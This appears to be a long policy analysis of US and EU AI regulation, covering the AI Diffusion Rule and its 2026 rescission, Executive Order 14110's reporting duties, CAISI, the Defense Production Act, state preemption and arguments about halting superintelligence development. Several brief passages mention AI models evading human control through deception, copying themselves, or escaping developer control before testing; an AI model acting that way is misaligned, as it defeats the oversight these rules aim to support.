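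### Friendly countries in the second tier

The AI Diffusion Rule sorted the world into three tiers, with different limits on buying American AI chips. Only 18 allies and partners were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and Israel were in the middle tier, and the EU's single market was split between the two. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In its announcement, it said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks. The department also called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

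Critics objected on commercial grounds that countries unable to rely on American chips would look for other suppliers. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* summarises their fear that competitors would fill the gap and eventually match American industry. That would hurt Nvidia, and it would also make a halt harder to enforce, because the United States can use chips to control AI development only while most developers depend on American technology.

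The rule's defenders could answer that it had a purpose that a narrower rule would not serve. Jenner & Block explain that it was meant both to keep most AI data centres in the United States and allied countries and to limit what adversaries could buy. A rule aimed only at China can be evaded, because smugglers and Chinese subsidiaries can operate from friendly countries.

The Trump administration has since accepted much of this. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and, in the same document, required licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, a US treaty ally. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the choice by citing a higher than normal risk that chips sent to these countries will end up elsewhere. It also threatens to downgrade the export status of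 countries that tolerate evasion. The new rule is narrower than Biden's, and it exempts companies headquartered in the United States if exporters report the transactions. So the complaint that Biden's rule covered too many countries still stands, but the administration can hardly object to treating friendly countries differently.

None of this is an objection to a halt as such. A halt would require control of chips in every country that has many of them, and governments would probably resent it less if they had helped write the rules. MIRI's draft treaty might still provoke a similar complaint, since it gives vetoes only to the United States and China.

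### Duties that begin before the standards exist

The European Commission's case for delay was more practical. Under the AI Act, a company that sells a high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants, has to show that it meets broad legal requirements for things like accuracy and human oversight. European standards bodies were supposed to turn these requirements into technical specifications, which a company could follow and presume that it complied, but the specifications were late. The law firm Cooley writes that the late specifications created "genuine legal uncertainty" about how companies could demonstrate compliance, and that both industry and member states had raised concerns.

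It is hard to defend fining a company for failing to meet an unfinished standard. Small companies would probably suffer most, because large ones can pay lawyers to guess what a regulator will accept.

However, the Act never made the standards compulsory. A company could show by other means that it met the requirements, and the Commission could write common specifications itself if the standards bodies were late. Making a law wait for standards also gives the people who write them influence over when it starts, and many of them work for the companies it will bind. The Commission first proposed tying the start date to the standards, with a final deadline, but Parliament and the Council avoided this problem by choosing fixed dates.

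The EU also acted as if timing was its real concern. It kept the duties on general-purpose models and, as Cooley notes, used the same amendment to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Parliament and the Council rejected the Commission's proposal to drop a registration duty for companies that judge their own systems not to be high-risk.

A ban above a compute threshold would avoid most of the difficulty, because counting operations is much easier than deciding whether a hiring system is accurate enough, though regulators would still have to agree on how to count. The argument has more force against licensing schemes, in which officials judge whether a system is safe. The EU delayed the duty until companies could know what it required, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill would make developers wait until the government had written its rules.

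### Fifty sets of state rules

Trump gave three reasons for acting against state AI laws in Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025. He said fifty different regimes would be hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states were forcing developers to build ideological bias into their models, citing Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and that some state laws reached beyond the state's borders. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", Broadband Breakfast reported.

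The strongest of the three arguments is that one state's rules can affect people in other states. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so it may have to build that model to meet the strictest large state's rules. California legislators would then be deciding what people in Texas can use, even though Texans can't vote for them.

State rules for frontier models, though, differ less than the order suggests. The state bills that CSIS compared share their main duties. California's SB 53 also puts little burden on start-ups, since its main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The complaint about a patchwork fits laws on hiring, housing and credit better, because these affect many more companies and differ more from state to state.

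The White House also combined two separate requests, one for a single national standard and one for that standard to be "minimally burdensome". The inconvenience of having fifty laws supports only the first, since Congress could give companies a single standard by copying the strictest state law. EPIC called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast. Floor preemption, which Trahan now supports, would address EPIC's concern better than the companies'.

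Supporters of a halt can agree with most of the patchwork argument. No state could halt AI development by itself, because a developer could move its training runs to another state.

### Why rules should be easy to revise

Several of these arguments rest on a more general one, that governments should avoid fixing rules for a technology they do not yet understand. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, governments can change its course easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it and change is expensive. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct.

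Export controls on chips show that an agency can update rules faster than Congress can. In 2022 the Commerce Department restricted chips partly by how fast they exchanged data with one another. Nvidia designed slower-connecting versions for China, and a year later the department rewrote the rule to cover them. The November 2026 rule addresses a newer loophole, in which Chinese companies rent chips in other countries' data centres over the internet. It covers data centres that supply such customers with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure used in US export law, or roughly the power of 760 H100s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) described the rule as a response to rapid advances in cloud computing in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote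 Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). BIS released the rule on 15 November and it took effect four days later, while Congress would have needed at least months.

The same department had also used this freedom to relax controls on China ten months earlier. Officials who can tighten a rule in four days can loosen it just as quickly, and the companies it restricts will ask them to do so.

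Preemption fits poorly with this argument. If nobody knows yet which AI rules work, that is a reason to let states try different ones and copy what succeeds. A permanent federal ban on state AI laws would itself be a rule that Congress would find hard to correct. The three-year limit in the Obernolte–Trahan draft makes its preemption easier to reconcile with Collingridge.

### The ITIF's objection to banning advanced AI

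The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, has a broader objection to bans on advanced AI. Its 2019 paper *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, sets out the reasoning. Under the precautionary principle, governments restrict a technology until its makers show that it is safe. Castro and McLaughlin prefer what they call the innovation principle, under which governments let people use new technology and deal with specific harms as they appear. They argue that most innovations benefit society and that the risks are usually modest and reversible. A ban also harms people who are easy to overlook, such as a patient who dies because a better diagnostic tool came years late.

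In 2023, weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, Castro and Patrick Grady added a historical argument in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by the ITIF's Center for Data Innovation. They describe a cycle in which alarm about a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. On this account, policymakers who act near the peak regulate fears that would have passed anyway.

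The innovation principle would count against any halt, even a well-drafted one that many countries joined, unlike the complaints about second-tier countries and late standards. But the principle depends on the risks being reversible, as when a faulty product can be recalled or a patient compensated, and human extinction could not be reversed. Supporters of a halt can accept the principle for nearly every technology, including narrow AI, and say that superintelligence is the exception.

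The history of panics is weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. That history does show that confident public alarm is a poor guide to danger. Alarm from the people building the technology is somewhat better evidence, though Amodei, Musk and Altman all run companies that might gain from rules their smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

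The ITIF's point about hidden victims still holds. The narrow AI that a halt permits would bring some of the medical benefits, but probably not all of them. Supporters of a halt have to argue that avoiding the danger justifies that loss.

### The cost of a lasting mistake

A lasting rule helps people who want to build a halt on existing law, but those who think the rule is wrong see its durability as a harm that grows every year it stays in force.

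The EU adopted its law on genetically modified crops in 2001, about a decade before scientists developed CRISPR, a gene-editing method that can make small, precise changes without adding DNA from another species. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the law covered gene-edited crops too. Many plant scientists thought this made no sense, but the European Commission did not propose to loosen the rules until 2023. By comparison, the quick amendment of the AI Act looks like a success, because lawmakers found a problem and dealt with it before the duties began.

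An unnecessary halt could be a much larger mistake of this kind, because for as long as it lasted, people would go without whatever superintelligence could safely have given them. Governments could lift the halt once they had good evidence that it was unnecessary, but if they lifted a necessary halt by mistake, they might not be able to correct the mistake. How durable a halt should be therefore depends on how likely superintelligence is to be catastrophic. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million should want a law that is easy to repeal, while MIRI's staff, who think catastrophe is probable, have good reason to make their treaty as hard to leave as they can.

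Regular reviews might partly satisfy both sides, but a law also has to specify what happens when a review ends in deadlock. The halt would continue under MIRI's draft but lapse under a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

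## Executive Order 14110 and what outlasted its revocation

The fate of Joe Biden's executive order on AI shows how much can survive when measures that could support a halt depend on a president's signature. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and Donald Trump revoked it 448 days later. Developers no longer have to report their training runs to the federal government, but the testing institute that the Commerce Department set up alongside the order still exists under another name.

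### What developers had to report

The part of the order most relevant to a halt is a short section that required the Commerce Department to impose reporting duties within 90 days. The section relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Much of the order dealt with other matters, such as civil rights, skilled immigration and the government's own use of AI.

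The duties applied to any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. Under the definition in the Federal Register (2023), such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

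A company had to tell the government about training that was under way or planned, so officials could learn of a run before it began. It also had to say who held the model's weights and how it protected them from theft. Finally, it had to report the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do dangerous things. These included any tests of whether the model could copy itself. Until the government published guidance on testing, a company had to report only the tests it had chosen to run.

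The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if they were trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. Both thresholds were provisional. The Commerce Department was supposed to replace them and update them regularly, so it could have lowered them without going back to the president or Congress.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power, even if nobody had trained a large model on it. The threshold was 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days. At the speed per chip that MIRI's figures imply, it would contain roughly 100,000 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty would require any cluster of more than 16 H100s to be registered.

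Biden also wanted American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. He relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and built on an order that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when Biden left office.

### Whether any model crossed the thresholds

In January 2024 the White House said the Commerce Department had begun using the DPA to require developers to report. BIS, the department's export-control office, also ran a pilot survey that year. The DPA generally keeps such answers confidential, so the public must rely on outside estimates of which developers should have reported.

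The best estimates for general models come from *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computation used to train published models. The first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, four weeks after Trump revoked the order. On this evidence, no developer released a model above the main threshold while the order was in force.

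The duty applied to training, though, and Epoch AI points out that developers release models some time after training them. In early January 2025 Musk said that Grok-3 had finished pretraining, usually the longest stage. If the compute estimate is right, Grok-3 probably passed 10^26 operations before Trump took office, and xAI should have told the government about the run while still planning it. In September 2024 xAI had also announced a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis, which was close to the reporting threshold for clusters.

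Developers crossed the biology threshold earlier. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* identified one model above it, a protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, which took about 6 × 10^23 operations. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap trained it on 768 Nvidia chips between January and June 2023, before the order existed, and the order probably would not have covered a Chinese project anyway. At least one American developer passed the threshold while the order was in force. In June 2024 EvolutionaryScale, a New York start-up, announced a protein model called ESM3 and said that training had taken more than 10^24 operations, over ten times the threshold.

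The biology threshold was also easy to avoid because it covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data. Epoch AI calculated that a developer could use 10^25 FLOP to train a general model on all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences in the main public databases, and the training data would still be mostly other data. The developer would not have had to report the model under either threshold.

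Trump revoked the order just as models were beginning to exceed its main threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would matter much more now. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030.

### The revocation and the review that followed

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. It lists 78 revoked orders and memoranda, with the AI order 59th (Federal Register, 2025). Others deal with subjects as varied as clean cars and the Supreme Court. In the introduction, Trump criticises diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI.

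Revoking an order does not automatically cancel what agencies have done under it. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, Trump told three of his advisers to review every policy, regulation and other action that agencies had taken under Biden's order and identify any that might get in the way of American dominance in AI. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law", according to the Federal Register. If an agency could not do so at once, it had to grant every exemption that the existing rules allowed, so a company could have escaped a duty well before the agency formally removed it.

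Some rules for federal agencies survived the review. Executive Order 14179 gave the White House budget office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI. The replacements, issued in April 2025, kept the agencies' chief AI officers, their public lists of AI uses and a duty to manage the risks of "high-impact" systems. One likely reason is that Congress had required guidance on AI by statute in 2020 and the lists in 2022, so the office could not drop the subject. But these rules do not bind developers, as the rules for a halt would have to.

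### The unfinished reporting rule

No statute specifically created the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act lets a president demand information from companies, but it does not require anyone to request it from AI developers. Once Trump revoked the order, the Commerce Department was no longer instructed to collect the reports, and it had not finished a regulation that might have kept the duty in force.

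The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after Biden's order. It would have added AI to the regulations that BIS uses for surveys of the defence industry. The law firm briefing *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, from Akin Gump, explains that companies would have reported every quarter on large models and clusters, including their plans for the next six months. BIS would then have sent them further questions.

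The six-month forecast would have been the most useful part for a halt, because officials could have acted before a company committed to a training run. Companies with nothing to report would also have had to confirm this each quarter, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. A company hiding a run would then have had to lie to the government, which is riskier than staying silent.

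In other ways the proposal was narrower than the order. It counted a cluster only if its machines exchanged data at 300 gigabits per second or more, while the order's threshold was 100. Akin Gump's list of the proposal's thresholds has no lower one for biology, so a model like ESM3 would apparently no longer have been covered.

The proposal rested mainly on Biden's order and the DPA, according to *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* by the law firm Steptoe. If the department had finished the rule before January 2025, the revocation would have removed the order but left the DPA as a legal basis. Trump's officials would then have had to rescind the rule or refuse to enforce it, and they would probably have done so within months, as they did with the AI Diffusion Rule. Still, a later administration could have revived an unenforced rule, whereas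 a proposal is not binding.

The department seemingly could have finished the reporting rule in time, since it published the Diffusion Rule, which was far longer and more controversial, in the last week of Biden's term. Officials may have thought that chip exports were more urgent, or that the reporting rule could wait because the pilot survey was already running. Without a final rule, the reporting duty depended on the order until its revocation, and only the duty's threshold survived, in state law.

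### How the AI Safety Institute became CAISI

Revoking Biden's order did not abolish the AI Safety Institute, because the order had not created it. The order required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards, to write guidelines for testing AI. The department announced the institute two days after the order was issued and placed it inside NIST.

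The institute relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. The agreements did not depend on the reporting duty, so they did not lapse with it.

The institute had also gained some defenders. In October 2024 more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis. This fits Pierson's account of policy feedback, although Congress did not pass such a law.

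The institute's director left in February 2025. In June Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Yet he kept the voluntary agreements and the testing for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. CAISI would also evaluate foreign AI systems and help to resist foreign regulation of American companies. In September 2025 it published an evaluation that found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek performed worse than American models and were easier for attackers to hijack.

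Both administrations needed people who could test whether a model helps with cyberattacks, and Trump's officials wanted Chinese models tested as well as American ones. That expertise would be of some use in a halt, because any authority enforcing one would need people who understand frontier models, and a government cannot train them in a few weeks. But CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over a model, and a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress.

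CAISI's survival is weak evidence that institutions last longer than duties, because CAISI imposed no requirements on companies and may have survived for that reason. An office that punished developers for late reports might have closed the same week the order was revoked.

### The partial return in 2026

In May 2026 the White House came close to regulating frontier models more strictly than Biden had. A draft executive order contained a mandatory 90-day review of the models, whereas Biden had required only reports. The White House withdrew the draft on 21 May.

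Trump signed a milder order in June. It lets the government access models for up to 30 days, but only if developers agree, and it includes a clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. Congress could still create a licence, and a later president could remove the clause, but it shows how far the White House had moved from the draft in a few weeks.

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The next president could disband it. It can use only the powers its members' agencies already hold, unless Congress gives it new ones.

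Trump signed his own order about 17 months after revoking Biden's. His change of course suggests that even a government hostile to AI regulation comes to want information about the most capable models. This supports the view of people who want to base a halt on existing law, because they expect officials to need the same tools whatever their politics.

The voluntary testing that returned is less useful for a halt than the Biden order that Trump revoked. That order required companies to report training they were still planning, whereas officials can now examine a model only once it exists. A voluntary scheme is also least effective against a developer with something to hide. If superintelligence is as dangerous as MIRI's staff believe, a test after training may come too late, because the model could already have escaped its developer's control.

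### Whether a later president could restore the duty

The reporting duty rested on the DPA, which still allows the president to demand information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of the industries that support national defence. Trump's revocation changed neither this power nor a 2012 order by Barack Obama that delegates DPA powers to government departments, so a commerce secretary could probably survey AI developers without a new order from the president.

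BIS still carries out surveys of this kind. In November 2026, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturers on obstacles to industrial 3D printing. Newsroom America lists the survey under the DPA. To survey AI developers instead, BIS would need a different questionnaire, and it already has one from its pilot survey.

A president who wanted to restore the full reporting duty could reissue Biden's text on the first day in office. Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the duty, and the White House said the department met that deadline, so reports could start to arrive within about three months. A permanent regulation would take longer, but the DPA exempts its regulations from most of the usual procedure and normally requires only 30 days of public comment.

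The DPA may not be in force when that president needs it, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times since 1950, but the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. Congress then extended it to 30 January 2026 and later to 30 September. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) extends it again, to 11 December 2026. Trump signed that extension into law on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending bill, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026).

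*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists the few sections of the Act that never expire. The power to demand information is not among them, but the section that grants this power says that it continues for two years after the Act ends. During a lapse, a company that did not want to report could ask a court which provision prevails.

A longer renewal is possible. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a House bill that would extend the Act to 30 September 2031. A committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April, but as of August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. If the House bill passed, the next president would have the power for more than two and a half years after taking office in January 2029. The bill would also let the president make companies put government contracts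 first only in declared emergencies. Biden's reporting duty did not use that power, so the limit should not affect it.

A restored duty could also fail in court. No judge ever ruled on Biden's use of the DPA. Critics said Congress wrote the Act to secure military supplies, not to supervise commercial software indefinitely. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, federal judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. The government would still have a decent case, because the armed forces now depend on AI and the Act expressly covers studies of industry. A single survey would be easier to defend than quarterly reports with no end date.

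The penalties are weak for an industry this rich. A person who wilfully refuses to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would hardly affect a company, though the risk of prison might worry its executives.

Even a quick restoration would come too late to prevent the training runs that have taken place since January 2025. Officials could use the DPA to ask what developers had built in those runs, and companies might still have the records.

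## The AI Diffusion Rule and its suspension by press release

The reporting duty Biden imposed lapsed partly because the Commerce Department never turned it into a regulation. The department did issue the AI Diffusion Rule as a regulation, but for 18 months the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations while officials ignored it. It still legally bound exporters, but only the government could punish them for breaking it, and the government had announced that it would not.

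### What the rule would have done

Before 2025, American companies needed licences to send advanced AI chips to China and a few dozen other countries. The Diffusion Rule extended this requirement to the whole world but eased it for friendly countries. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes the rule's aim as spreading AI to users who raised no security concerns while keeping American and allied technology from strategic competitors.

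Buyers in the top tier were largely exempt, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes stayed mostly shut out. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, counts more than 120 countries in the tier between them. Most of these could import the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, and data-centre operators that met security standards could apply for permission to exceed that. To enforce such caps, officials would have had to track the computing power going to each country, as they would in a halt.

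The rule also created the first US export control on AI model weights. It covered closed models, whose weights are kept private, if they were trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's executive order. It exempted models weaker than the best one with published weights. According to GAO, companies also had to treat some training of these models as a warning sign and check whether the finished weights could legally be exported. A cloud company would therefore have had to ask what a foreign customer was training on its chips.

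The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) adds that basic security duties for authorised data centres would have begun in January 2026. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule.

### A rescission that did not happen

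The department made the announcement in a press release whose web and PDF versions differed slightly. Officials wrote in the web version that they had "announced" a rescission of the rule, and in the PDF that they had "initiated" one. They promised to publish a formal notice of rescission and, at some later date, a replacement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Until then, enforcement staff were not to enforce the rule.

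BIS used more formal methods for other rules that year. In September 2025 it rescinded Biden-era licence requirements for firearms by publishing a final rule that responded to public comments, as Thompson Hine's *BIS Rescinds Previous Firearms Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes. In November it published a Federal Register notice that suspended, until 9 November 2026, a rule extending export restrictions to companies majority-owned by blacklisted firms. By contrast, the suspension of the Diffusion Rule had no end date.

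BIS tried earlier to replace the Diffusion Rule. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had proposed in its published plans for that rule to rescind only "portions" of the Diffusion Rule.

### The GAO decision

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. If it was, the department should have sent it to Congress before acting on it. GAO asked the department for its legal views and published its decision, B-337935, on 12 May 2026.

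GAO first considered the department's promise to rescind the Diffusion Rule. The department said that it had only begun the process and that the rule would remain in the code until the rescission was complete. GAO agreed that Congress had nothing to review yet, because the department had taken none of the steps needed to rescind the rule. The withdrawn draft does not change this, since a draft under White House review has no legal effect.

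GAO concluded, however, that the instruction not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That act uses the definition in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, the main statute on how federal agencies make decisions. Roughly, a rule is an agency's statement about the future that carries out, interprets or sets law or policy. GAO reasoned that the instruction qualified because it covered every exporter, applied from then on and reversed the previous administration's policy.

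The department objected that the announcement was not final. It cited *Soundboard Association v. FTC*, a 2018 case in which a federal appeals court applied a test under which an agency's action is final only if it completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The department said its announcement was only a first step towards a new regulation.

GAO answered that courts use this test to decide when a private party can sue, whereas the Congressional Review Act concerns what Congress may review. It thought the instruction was final anyway, because the department had not issued it as a draft or asked for comments, and had already told its staff to follow it. By contrast, GAO had found in 2024 that draft guidance from NIST was not a rule, because NIST was collecting comments and planned to revise the text.

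The department also argued that agencies always choose which violations to pursue. The Act exempts rules about an agency's own procedures if they do not substantially affect outsiders, and GAO had applied this exemption to enforcement policies before, as in January 2024, when it accepted a 12-month grace period for student-loan borrowers who missed payments. But those borrowers still owed the money, interest kept accumulating, and the usual penalties would return when the year ended. The chip policy had no such limits, and GAO found that the department was "operating as if the rule were already rescinded".

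The department also told GAO that the policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the policy would not substantially affect outsiders.

GAO's argument is stronger. Every agency with limited staff lets some violations go, but companies still have a reason to comply because they do not know which violations the agency will ignore. A public promise never to enforce a rule removes that reason.

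### Why the decision changed so little

Under GAO's reasoning, the department could not lawfully put the policy into effect before sending it to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury reported after the decision that BIS had not sent it and had not said whether it would. GAO cannot force an agency to comply, and the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing whether an agency has complied. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip rules, also exempts BIS's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. A company or campaign group that wanted the Diffusion Rule enforced therefore had almost no way to sue.

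Congress could still act. On 18 May 2026 Warren had the decision printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate usually treats the printing of a GAO opinion as the start of the period for disapproving a rule that an agency has not submitted. During that period, 30 senators can force a resolution out of committee, and a simple majority can pass it because it cannot be filibustered.

A disapproval resolution would have cancelled the non-enforcement policy and, as Pillsbury explains, barred the department from issuing another in "substantially the same form". But Trump could have vetoed the resolution. Congress did not enact one, and the department never enforced the rule. Even a successful resolution might have achieved little, because BIS could have decided case by case not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, or rescinded it through the proper procedure.

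The Congressional Review Act thus gives little protection to a rule the president dislikes. Congress designed it to stop agencies from acting, and it works best when a new president and a friendly majority in Congress want to cancel rules the previous administration issued late in its term.

### Confusion over older controls on Chinese companies

The suspension also cast doubt on a control the department said it wanted to keep. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary in another country. This control was in the same paragraph of the export regulations as the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, which BIS was no longer enforcing.

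BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 to settle the matter. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* says the 2023 duty "remains fully in force". Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) explains that the duty is older than the Diffusion Rule, so the suspension did not affect it. BIS had paused enforcement only of the licence requirements based on a chip's destination, and only for sales that did not involve companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes.

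Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that an 18-month gap in enforcement may have let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. Trump officials disputed that there was ever a gap. The 18-month figure looks too long, since the guidance came just over a year after the press release. The officials are probably right about the law, because suspending a new rule should not remove an older one. But exporters had to work this out themselves for a year. BIS could have avoided the problem by publishing a notice that listed the paragraphs it was suspending.

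Morrison Foerster describes similar uncertainty about parts of the Diffusion Rule that only codified earlier BIS guidance. The rule also helped exporters by creating new exceptions to the licence requirements. A company that used one of these exceptions was relying on a rule that the department was treating as if it did not exist.

### What the department finally removed

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, 555 days after the press release. The rescission was the last of four changes in a newer rule, which was mainly about Chinese companies' remote use of American chips. BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the newer rule.

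GAO had suggested that the department would need notice and comment to rescind the rule. BIS instead rescinded it with a single document that took effect on publication, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. It could apparently have done the same in May 2025.

According to Gayed, who writes a newsletter for investors, BIS deleted the country tiers and caps, the scheme for authorising data centres and the worldwide licence requirement. It also removed every part of the control on model weights, including the warning sign about training and the definition of "model weights". Nothing replaced that control, so US export law no longer has one written specifically for the weights of frontier models.

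But Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule, an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the "foreign direct product rule" for advanced chips. The foreign direct product rule lets the United States require licences for chips made abroad with American technology. It would be more useful in a halt than the caps, because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips and the United States could not otherwise control sales of those chips to other countries.

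Gayed calls the November rule one of the largest "deregulatory reversals in modern technology policy", while Morrison Foerster sees it as part of a trend towards tighter chip controls that began in October 2022. Morrison Foerster's description fits better for China. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The new rule narrows that exemption considerably. A data centre that already sells large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies has 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

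The China controls also have defenders that the worldwide caps lacked. In *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), from the House Select Committee on the CCP, the committee's Republican chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect America's lead in AI. Nvidia and its foreign customers wanted the caps gone, and few people in Congress had a comparable reason to save them. Controls aimed at a rival therefore look more durable than the worldwide controls that a halt would need.

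### How a later administration could revive the rule

Before the rescission, a new commerce secretary could have revived the Diffusion Rule with an instruction to staff, but a later administration would now have to issue a new regulation.

Reinstating the controls would still be fairly easy. The Export Control Reform Act continues to authorise licence requirements for chips and model weights, and BIS can put a rule into effect without first seeking public comment. It would have to send the rule to Congress, but a president who supported the rule could veto a disapproval resolution. Officials could not just republish Biden's text, because its caps ran only through 2027 and new limits would have to be based on the chips available at the time. Biden's officials gave companies 120 days between publication and the main compliance date, and a new government would probably allow about as long.

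According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the commerce secretary can add countries to the five covered by the November rule's licence requirement after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. A later secretary could use this power as a shortcut to rebuild much of the Diffusion Rule's geographical reach, one country at a time. Doing so would not bring back the caps or the control on model weights, and American companies would still be exempt.

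One administration can revive controls this way, but the next can suspend them again. Congress could make chip controls more durable by putting them in a statute, which a president can ignore, as the TikTok ban showed, but cannot rescind. The annual defence bill is a common vehicle because it nearly always passes. In December 2025, negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of that year's bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China.

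### What companies' reliance on the suspension would change

The rescission did not clearly settle what happens to companies that ignored the rule while it was in the code. One example would be an American company that sent a large shipment of chips to Switzerland in June 2025 without the licence the rule required. Pillsbury warned in May 2026 that the government has five years to bring a case over such exports. For sales made between May 2025 and November 2026, that period ends between May 2030 and November 2031, well into the next presidential term.

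Pillsbury also pointed to General Prohibition 10, which forbids anyone to sell, finance, service or otherwise handle goods they know were exported illegally. In principle, a firm that repaired the Swiss servers could be liable as well.

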